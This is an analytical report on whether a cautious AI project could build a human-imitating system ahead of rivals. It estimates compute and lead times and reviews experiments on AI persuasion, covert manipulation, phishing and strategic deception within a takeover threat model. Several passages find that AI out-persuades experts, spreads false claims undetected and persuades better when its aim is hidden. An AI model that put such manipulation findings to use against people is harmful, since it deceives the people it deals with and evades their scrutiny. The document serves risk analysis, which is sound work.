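Centaur is the best-known attempt to build a general model of human choices. Binz and colleagues collected data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 participants made 10.7 million choices, and rewrote it as text. They trained an open language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict each choice from the preceding text, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Training took about five days on one chip, so the computing cost very little by the standards of large AI companies.

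The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose records they had kept out of training. On average, it gave the choice a participant actually made a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for models psychologists had designed for each task. (These are geometric means, converted from the reported prediction errors.) Centaur also did better than Llama when the experimenters changed the story around a familiar task or added a third option to a choice between two. In a test of logical reasoning, which Centaur's training had not covered, Centaur scored 19 per cent on the same measure and Llama 15 per cent.

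Centaur is given all of a participant's earlier choices when it predicts the next one. To imitate a person, a model has to continue from its own earlier choices instead. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested both abilities with three tasks. In one, a player repeatedly chooses between two options, which pay out 80 per cent and 20 per cent of the time. After 50 rounds, the odds swap without warning, and people usually notice and switch after several rounds. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices in this task better than Llama did. When Centaur played by itself, it adapted less well than Llama, and in some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end.

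Predicting a person one step at a time can be easier than acting like one for a whole task, even though Yudkowsky is right that perfect prediction would be harder. For example, someone who predicts that a player will always repeat the last choice will be right nearly every time, because players seldom switch. But if the same rule is used to play, it never switches, whereas real players sometimes do.

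Namazova and colleagues also found that Centaur failed to explore as people do in a task that was part of its training, and that it made far more errors than people in a card-sorting test that wasn't. Binz and colleagues, however, had reported human-like exploration when they ran Centaur alone on the exploration task. The successful runs in *Centaur* covered only a few of the 160 experiments. Whichever group is right, the leader can't rely on prediction scores to judge whether an imitation will keep behaving like a person when it runs on its own.

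*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes later systems trained on other kinds of data: large social surveys, the behavioural science literature and social media. It also describes GeCCo, in which a language model writes small models of human decision-making as computer code. GeCCo matched or beat Centaur without fine-tuning. Computing power doesn't seem to limit this work, so a leader with more chips may gain little here.

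### From averages to individuals

Predicting how a group will answer survey questions already takes little compute. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that runs on a laptop and needs no interviews. On 400 comparisons from opinion surveys, it was about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. When the questions were new but came from familiar surveys, about 4.5 per cent of its predicted answers would have to move to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6 per cent if every group is assumed to answer like the country as a whole. A rival whose agent only has to predict roughly how groups will react won't have to wait for a better model of people.

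Individuals are harder to model. An earlier version of the interview study became well known for an accuracy of 85 per cent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this meant the predictions were 85 per cent as accurate as participants were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later. In the revised study, Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and reported the raw figures. The table shows how accurate its predictions were from demographic details alone and from each person's interview and survey answers. For comparison, it also shows the accuracy of giving everyone the same typical answer and the participants' own consistency after two weeks.

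| What the model had to predict | Same answer for everyone | Demographics only | Interview and survey | Participants, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey answers (accuracy, higher is better) | 59.3% | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality traits (average error on a scale of 1 to 5) | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Choices in economic games (average error on a scale of 0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

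On the survey, the model's accuracy was two-thirds of the way from the accuracy of guessing the typical answer to the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers. That is impressive for a system that had never seen the person answer the question, but part of it was retrieval. The interviews directly stated the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten.

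Most of the gain from detailed personal data can disappear when the questions are less closely related to that data. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built models of individuals from their answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. They scored each prediction by how close it came to the person's answer, with 1 as a perfect match. The models averaged 0.748, while models given only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746. Random answers scored 0.629, so even a high score could mean little. The full models were better at ranking people, but their predictions had an average correlation of only about 0.20 with the real answers.

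Newer language models may partly explain the difference between the two studies. Park and colleagues repeated several of Peng's checks and found that their predictions based on interviews and surveys resembled the individual more than the demographic stereotype. But *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested personality predictions, warns that a low average error doesn't by itself show that a model has captured an individual. In many of its tests, the models' predictions stayed close to what they would have guessed about anyone.

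The leader may need only a system that acts like a capable and decent person, rather than a faithful copy of a particular person. That is a lower standard than these studies apply, but it is much harder to check because there is no real person whose decisions the leader can compare with the system's.

### Why surveys say little about pressure

Survey respondents have nothing at stake in their answers. The leader's imitations would face people who had something to lose and might be trying to catch them out, and the imitations would have to behave as their trainers would in the same position. The economic games come closest to this of the evidence above, because Park and colleagues let participants win real money. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

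In these games, the interviews and surveys didn't improve the model's predictions. Its error was slightly higher with them than with demographics alone, and no lower than if it had predicted the average choice for everyone. Its choices also tended to be closer than the participants' to those that would earn the most money. Park and colleagues suggest that people's accounts of themselves may not reveal how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

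*SimBench* (2025), a collection of 20 datasets, similarly shows that language models simulate people's stated opinions best and do worse on risky choices and moral dilemmas. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) also reports that, in healthcare decisions, models can simulate people's responses at some stages of their thinking but differ from them systematically when the decision has consequences.

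Poor prediction under pressure would also be a problem for the rival if Cohen is right that a takeover depends on understanding suspicion and strategy. But the rival's agent can try something, see how people react and adjust, and its training rewards it for doing so. An imitation is supposed to be safe because it reacts as its trainers would, so it has failed if it reacts differently, even if its action works.

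More examples of real choices might help the leader. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' responses, including their choices in the games. This reduced the error to 0.24, but only because the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. To learn how particular people behave when they have something to lose, the leader would probably have to record them in many such situations. Dai expected the leader to need this kind of specific, expensive data.

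## Measuring the leader's advantage in compute, data and time

Recording people in such situations takes money and time, and the leader's advantage limits how much of each it can spend. The estimate describes this advantage with f, the leader's compute divided by that of its strongest rival, and L, the leader's head start. Outsiders can roughly estimate f and L, but not m or r.

### Who has the computing power

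The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public figures. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, on owned or rented chips, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The last column divides each developer's median estimate by that of its largest competitor, which gives f if that developer is the cautious one.

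| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 0.91 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 0.68 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 0.57 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 0.35 |

Only OpenAI has an estimated ratio above 1, and even that is uncertain. If the errors in the top two estimates are independent, its true ratio to Google DeepMind could be from about 0.6 to 1.9. The company with the most chips may not be the most cautious, so someone assessing a particular project may have to start with an f below 1.

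The estimated lead also depends heavily on how it is measured. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows three comparisons of OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and a memo it wrote for investors put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, a ratio of about 1.4. Epoch's median estimates give a ratio of 1.5. But OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing that year and Anthropic $6.8 billion, a ratio of 2.4. The spending ratio may be higher because Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year, or because it paid less by relying more on Amazon's and Google's own chips. The capacity figure for Anthropic also comes from a competitor.

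The estimate should use only the compute each side puts into the race, because much of the total goes to serving customers. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and customers, while Anthropic spent most of its budget on research and training. If Anthropic's share was 60 per cent, OpenAI had only about 1.2 times as much research compute. A leader also has to decide how much of its research compute to put into the human imitation. If it gives half to ordinary products while its rival puts everything into stronger agents, its f halves.

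These ratios change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their computing power grows at the same rate as their spending, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic will shrink from 1.5 to about 1.1 in a year. A parent company could change f even faster. Google holds around 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. If Google gave them all to Google DeepMind, the lab would have nearly three times the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but Google would have to take computers away from its other businesses and its cloud customers, including Anthropic.

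A compute lead can be converted into time. If a rival's compute grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches the leader's present level after

log f ÷ log g years

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that growth rate (g = 4), a rival would reach the leader's current level in less than four weeks if the leader has 1.1 times as much compute, about 15 weeks if it has 1.5 times as much, and about 41 weeks if it has three times as much.

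Even this probably overstates the leader's advantage, because later developers often need less compute for the same result. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with about 11 times as much compute as Moonshot, a Chinese company, used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines the results of many tests. SpaceXAI's Grok 4 appears to have used over seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored slightly lower. Epoch labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very wide margin for compute alone to explain the scores.

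### How far apart the models are

Lags between models give a more direct estimate of L. Since developers' models take many different tests, the first step is to put them on one scale. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

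p = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the model abilities and task difficulties that together best fit all the results. The lag is how long ago the best model in the world had the trailing model's current ability.

Epoch AI's index uses a similar idea. Epoch reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so each point represents nearly four weeks of progress. At the end of May 2026, OpenAI's best score was 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. At that rate, Google was a little over two months behind OpenAI, Anthropic a little under three and Meta between three and four. However, the 90 per cent interval around each of the top scores is about 11 points wide, or about nine months of progress, so the true order could easily be different.

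Anthropic also had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, that it offered only to selected users. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) estimated its score at 161, which would have put Anthropic more than a month ahead of OpenAI instead of behind it. By November, models from both companies were at the top of the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The scores support a lead of two or three months at most, and it is not clear which company held it.

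The gaps are larger between American and Chinese models, and between closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. These two comparisons largely coincide because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. Besides Epoch and scaling01, two government bodies have measured these gaps. CAISI reported on the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and then published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only skill at cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used short tasks and attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours.

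| Trailing models | Source and test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI, capabilities index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI, capabilities index | 4, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI, five subjects | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, overall | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 |
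| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, Epoch's index | 5 |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch AI, cyberattacks | 6 to 7 |

### Why the measures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about two months behind. CAISI's estimate of eight months is based partly on private tests that no developer could have trained for. On one set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on CAISI's private programming test V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Kimi K3 looks nearly level on the Artificial Analysis index, but more than half of the index's weight goes to short programming problems and tasks for AI agents. Developers can see roughly what those tests involve and train for them.

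Analysts also disagree about when a model has caught up. Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag uses a generous rule. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if it wins in at least 5 per cent of them. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score outright gives a lag of six months. Dividing the average gap of 8 points by a rate of 14 points a year gives nearly seven months.

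Percentages are less informative because they don't show how many months a trailing project would need to catch up. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3 per cent in October 2026. DeepSeek's newest model had scored 81.1 on one benchmark and Anthropic's had scored 83.4. But by the same scores, DeepSeek's model missed about 14 per cent more points than Anthropic's.

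Sources also disagree about the trend. CAISI's chart shows China falling further behind, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites Artificial Analysis figures in which the gap holds steady. It also says CAISI probably has a political agenda. However, CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes it less likely that it deliberately picked tests to favor a conclusion.

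All these lags are measured from release dates, but a laboratory can use a model long before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Rivals may have unreleased models too, so the lags could overstate or understate the leader's advantage.

The lags in the table also measure how long ago the leader reached the rival's current level, whereas L in the formula is the time the rival will need to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 estimates both. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was at a level that American models had reached about five months earlier. Extending the trend in Chinese models, however, suggested that they would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Using separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, reduced this to just under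 nine months. The backward-looking lag is easier to measure, but it understates L if the rival is progressing more slowly than the leader did, and overstates it if copying makes catching up easier.

None of these tests measures how well a model understands people. UK AISI warns that its cyber results don't support conclusions about other abilities. The tests probably give the most useful figures for judging how close a rival is to an attack that relies on technical skill, but a company could be six months behind on them and still match or beat the leader at imitating people.

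### Which data could give a lead

Everyone who trains large models has most or all of the public text on the web, so that text gives the leader no advantage. A lasting data advantage would have to come from private records of behaviour, and the companies with the most suitable records may not have the most computing power.

OpenAI has the conversations of around a billion users. These show what people ask a machine for, and how they react when it advises or contradicts them. They contain much less of people trying to influence one another, which is the data required to train a model that imitates people. Conversation logs are better suited to reinforcement learning, because they pair the machine's action with the person's response. The largest collection of these logs could therefore help a rival using reinforcement learning more than it helps a leader using imitation.

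Messages and posts between people are a closer match, because they can show friendships, quarrels and deceptions developing over years. Meta has an enormous supply from Facebook and Instagram, SpaceXAI has the posts on X, and Google stores much of the world's email. Privacy law and the companies' own promises limit how they can use this data, and encryption hides the contents of WhatsApp messages from Meta. Even a complete archive would leave out what the writers were thinking and what they said in person, and it would rarely show which messages were lies.

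Developers can buy expert demonstrations from specialist firms, which recruit lawyers, programmers and salespeople to record how they work. These firms usually sell to several laboratories, so an advantage obtained this way may not last. Recording 1,000 people for a working year of 2,000 hours, at $30 an hour, would cost $60 million. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. A large developer could therefore easily afford the recordings, but would find it harder to shorten the year needed to make them.

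Developers can also generate simulated conversations, which give a model practice at using what it knows. But these conversations are only as accurate as the model's existing idea of people, so only real people can correct its mistaken views of how someone behaves under pressure.

No published study seems to have tested whether private behavioural data gives a lasting lead in modelling people, and the closest evidence is mixed. Training on psychology data gave Centaur an edge over an ordinary language model, but GeCCo soon did at least as well without such training. Nobody has tried this with long records of trust and deception, so a judge could reasonably assume that owning such records would save a project several months, but not that it would raise f.

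### How a lead shrinks

A rival can send the leader's model many questions and train its own model to answer the same way, a method called distillation. On 8 September 2026, the FBI and two other US agencies said that Chinese developers had deliberately extracted capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several of the Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation.

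Distillation seems to copy some abilities better than others. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July, yet *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest American models at cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason for the gap. That would make sense if American models refuse many requests for help with attacks, leaving rivals few good answers to copy. By September, Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth on the index as newer models came out.

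Rivals would find it much harder to copy a leader's human imitation if the leader never sold access to it. This protection would weaken only gradually once the imitations started dealing with outsiders, because outsiders would see their messages but could not question them at will. Rivals could still copy from the leader's ordinary products, which may contain most of what they need for a dangerous agent.

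Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would be far worse. The thief would have the finished model within days, and L would fall to about zero however many chips the leader had. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility, which suggests that no agreed standard exists yet. A stolen model that imitates humans would not be a dangerous reinforcement learner, but the thief could use it as the starting point for one.

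Ideas spread more slowly than weights, though still within months. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but didn't publish the full method. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and described how it was trained. Employees who change jobs also spread methods, and California, where many AI companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that forbid people from joining a competitor. Nobody has measured how many months of lead a company loses when a researcher leaves for a rival, but a new training method may be simple enough to explain in an afternoon.

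### How a lead grows

Governments can widen a lead by keeping chips from rivals. Chinese companies had avoided American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these overseas chips entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

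If Moonshot's research slowed by as much as its releases, a gap that would have taken it six months to close would take 12. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a milder forecast, in which the Chinese lag grows from between three and six months to as much as nine. That forecast includes the effects of both the chip rules and American companies' stronger defences against distillation.

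Chinese-made chips are unlikely to make up the difference soon. A Huawei-run AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. On these estimates, Huawei's chips for 2028 would provide about 1 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's.

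Chip controls, however, slow only the rivals they apply to, and the plan fails if any rival builds dangerous general AI before the leader reaches human-level manipulation. A cautious American project two or three months ahead of another American company gains no time when a Chinese competitor falls from six months behind to nine. The controls would matter a great deal if the other American companies had agreed to stop or had joined the leader.

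By speeding up AI research, AI could also widen the leader's advantage in ability without lengthening its head start in time, L. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when it builds AI researchers that make its progress 50 per cent faster, and its rival builds equally good ones when it reaches the same point six months later. By then, the leader is nine months ahead at the old pace, but the rival now works 50 per cent faster too and can cover that distance in six months. To gain time, the leader would need something its rival couldn't reproduce on reaching the same point, such as enough chips to run far more AI researchers. The leader could even lose time by selling access to its best models, because its rival could use them for research immediately.

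Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is mixed, even within one company. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the company's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

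Both could be right if improvements are getting harder to find and AI's help is keeping progress from slowing. Still, the October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements of how fast the company's models improved. Other results conflict too. Fist and colleagues note that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a faster trend, while Epoch's showed no recent acceleration as of August. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic is gaining 25 points a year on Epoch's index if the estimate for Mythos Preview is included, and 18 without it. A judge should probably add nothing to L for AI-driven research yet, but check again with each new generation of models.

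### Values for f and L

In the low case, a cautious project the size of Anthropic uses three-quarters of its research compute for the imitation, while a rival the size of OpenAI uses all of its research compute for a dangerous agent. If both devote the same share of their chips to research, f is about 0.5. L is zero because Epoch's scores can't rule out that the top laboratories are level or that a thief has the leader's weights.

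In the middle case, the cautious project is the largest developer and concentrates its compute on its goal as much as its rival does, so f is 1.1. With a lead of a little over two months, L is 10 weeks.

The high case assumes that the other American companies have stopped or joined the leader, so its strongest rival is Chinese and short of chips. An L of nine months, or 39 weeks, is then defensible. Nobody has published a good estimate of a single Chinese laboratory's total compute, but an f of 3 is modest compared with the elevenfold difference between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5.

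The last two columns show the window, W, calculated from these values and the two illustrative pairs of m and r used earlier.

| Case | f | L | W when m = 100 and r = 110 | W when m = 150 and r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0 | −90 weeks | −240 weeks |
| Middle | 1.1 | 10 weeks | 29 | −66 |
| High | 3 | 39 weeks | 116 | 49 |

If the imitation is the harder system to train, as Dai expected, a leader with a 10-week head start needs an f above 2.1 just to finish first. That is nearly twice the middle value, and more than any developer could reach unless it took over other companies' chips or its strongest rivals dropped out.

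## Testing whether a system can manipulate people as well as a person can

Even with enough compute and time, the leading project needs a way to tell when its system has reached human-level manipulation. Cohen's estimate uses human-level phishing as the threshold, while his plan requires human-level manipulation, and neither term is specific enough to determine what to measure. Several companies' models had reached human level by some definitions by the spring of 2026, but nobody has run the experiment needed to test for it under others.

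### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines persuasion as influencing someone through their own thinking, in a way they could in principle resist. Persuasion can be rational, which means openly using reasons and evidence, or manipulative, which means covertly exploiting weaknesses in how a person decides. Deception is manipulation that works by creating false beliefs. Coercion is not a form of persuasion. Cohen's plan needs manipulation in a broader sense that includes all of these.

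Most experiments test only persuasion by argument. Researchers can pay volunteers to hear the case for a policy, but an ethics board is unlikely to let them threaten people or lie to them for months. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, complains that people often conflate persuasion, which offers reasons that the listener can inspect and reject, with manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that scrutiny. A system could be much better at one than the other, because a liar has to keep the story consistent and notice when the target becomes suspicious, while someone with a sound argument can let the listener check it.

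Models also say false things by mistake. Jones and Bergen therefore reserve the term strategic deception for systems that deceive selectively, when an instruction or reward favours it. A test of skill at deception has to check for this selectivity, or it will count a system's errors as skill.

### Choices in designing a test

A test of opinions shows that a system can make a case, but not that anyone will act differently, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a stranger on a questionnaire. If the test measures actions instead, it can show that the system gets people to do something they would otherwise not have done. This is stronger evidence when people have to give up more to do it.

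If the targets know that someone is trying to influence them, the test measures how well the system can persuade people who are on guard. If they don't know, it measures whether the system can pursue an aim without revealing it, which is closer to what most people mean by manipulation.

The length of contact also matters. A single conversation tests how well the system can manipulate a stranger who has no time to check what it says. Over months, the system has to earn trust and remember what it has said, while the target hears from friends and colleagues who may disagree with it.

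Finally, a claim about human level needs a human comparison, and the people in it should be skilled and have a reason to try. Let A be the average change the system produces and H the average change that skilled people produce, both measured against a control group. The system has reached human level if

A − H > −ε

where ε is the largest shortfall the leader is willing to ignore. The experiment also has to be big enough for the whole margin of error to lie above −ε. A small study that finds no significant difference between a machine and an expert may simply have missed one.

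### One conversation about politics

The largest comparison with experts is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

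| Human persuaders | Number | Change they produced, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning elite debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The human debaters, who included four world champions, had favourable conditions. They picked the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

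Averages can hide exceptional individuals, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately, leaving out the canvassers, whom they analysed later. None of the 275 people did better than the AI's average of 13.9 points. The best, a coached debater, managed 9.9. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders.

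Earlier models were closer to ordinary people. eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* describes a 900-person experiment in which GPT-4 out-argued its human opponents in 64 per cent of debates. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies, which found that AI and people were about equally persuasive on average. Models therefore seem to have gone from matching ordinary people to beating champion debaters in about two years, at least in this kind of conversation.

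### How much of the lead comes from speed

The AI in these experiments wrote 294 words per message and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of the AI that waited as long as a debater and wrote messages of about the same length. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points, so this version passes the test above with ε set at 2.

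The number of factual claims probably explains much of the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could barely tell which persuaders were making things up, which suggests that a deliberate liar could have told many lies undetected in a 14-minute chat.

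Another experiment conflicts with this less than it first appears to. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of how AI talks people out of conspiracy theories, cut the AI's side of the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 without detectably weakening its effect. But the number of claims fell only from about 26 to 18. On the logarithmic scale that Hackenburg and colleagues used, that is about a third of the drop from 37 to 12, and the study could easily have missed the effect of so small a change. The shortened conversations were also still longer than the restricted AI's, which were roughly 350 words.

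Matching people at manipulation matters more to the leading project than beating them. A system that imitates humans would write messages about as long as its trainers' messages, so it should perform about as well as they do. It could reply much faster, but an instant reply would reveal that it was an AI to anyone who believed they were talking to a person.

Developers had trained the models in the experiment with reinforcement learning, though, not only to imitate humans, and the researchers had told them to use the approach that worked best in earlier studies. The results show that a language model can reach this version of the threshold, but not that a system trained only to imitate humans would.

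### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Participants talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person and the AI an extra 21.3p. The money was real, but people can easily give up a few pence. Many people also already approve of giving to a children's charity, so the result is weak evidence about whether an AI can get someone to act against their own interests.

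In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested covert influence on a real choice. Their 2,012 participants picked an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot, without knowing that the researchers wanted to promote a fifth of the products. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AI can persuade people to buy things. But the study compared the chatbots with a search engine, so it can't show whether they did as well as a good salesperson.

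Phishing trials come closer to Cohen's question because they measure an action and involve deception. In the best-known, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent 101 volunteers different kinds of email and counted how many clicked on a link. The click rate was 12 per cent for ordinary junk mail, 54 per cent for both human experts' emails and fully automated AI emails, and 56 per cent for AI emails that a person had checked.

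The AI and the experts had the same success rate, but each group had only about 25 people. The margin of error on the difference is therefore about 28 percentage points either way, so the experts could have been considerably better or worse than the AI. Hoxhunt, a company that sells training against phishing, reported in 2025 that its AI's simulated attacks were 31 per cent less effective than its human specialists' in 2023, 10 per cent less effective in November 2024 and 24 per cent more effective in March 2025. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in alarming its customers, but its figures and the academic trial both suggest that AI caught up with human experts around the end of 2024.

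Click rates on their own are almost useless for judging whether a system manipulates people as well as a person can, because they depend heavily on who receives the emails. When Heiding worked with the news agency Reuters in 2025 to send AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, only about 11 per cent clicked. The trial had no emails by human experts for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the AI did badly or the volunteers were careful.

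Getting someone to click a phishing link is also a small success, since it takes only a moment's inattention and the sender never has to answer a question. Phishing of this kind therefore depends less on understanding people well than a confidence trick does.

### Covert influence and longer contact

In the best experiment so far, covert influence changed people's opinions much less than open argument did. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about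 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. This is a good reason to doubt that ordinary chatbots will quietly change a whole population's views, but it is weaker evidence about manipulation by an agent with a purpose. The chatbot had to wait for users to mention the policy, while a coworker who wanted to change someone's mind would bring it up. The experiment also had no human comparison, and a friend under the same restrictions might have done no better.

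Hiding a chatbot's aim does seem to make it more persuasive once a conversation is under way. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in which telling people the chatbot was trying to persuade them halved its effect, from 12.6 points to 6.3. Labelling it as an AI made little difference. So the covert chatbot in the eight-week experiment probably failed because it had too few chances to persuade people, or argued too gently when it had one, not because people resist influence they haven't noticed.

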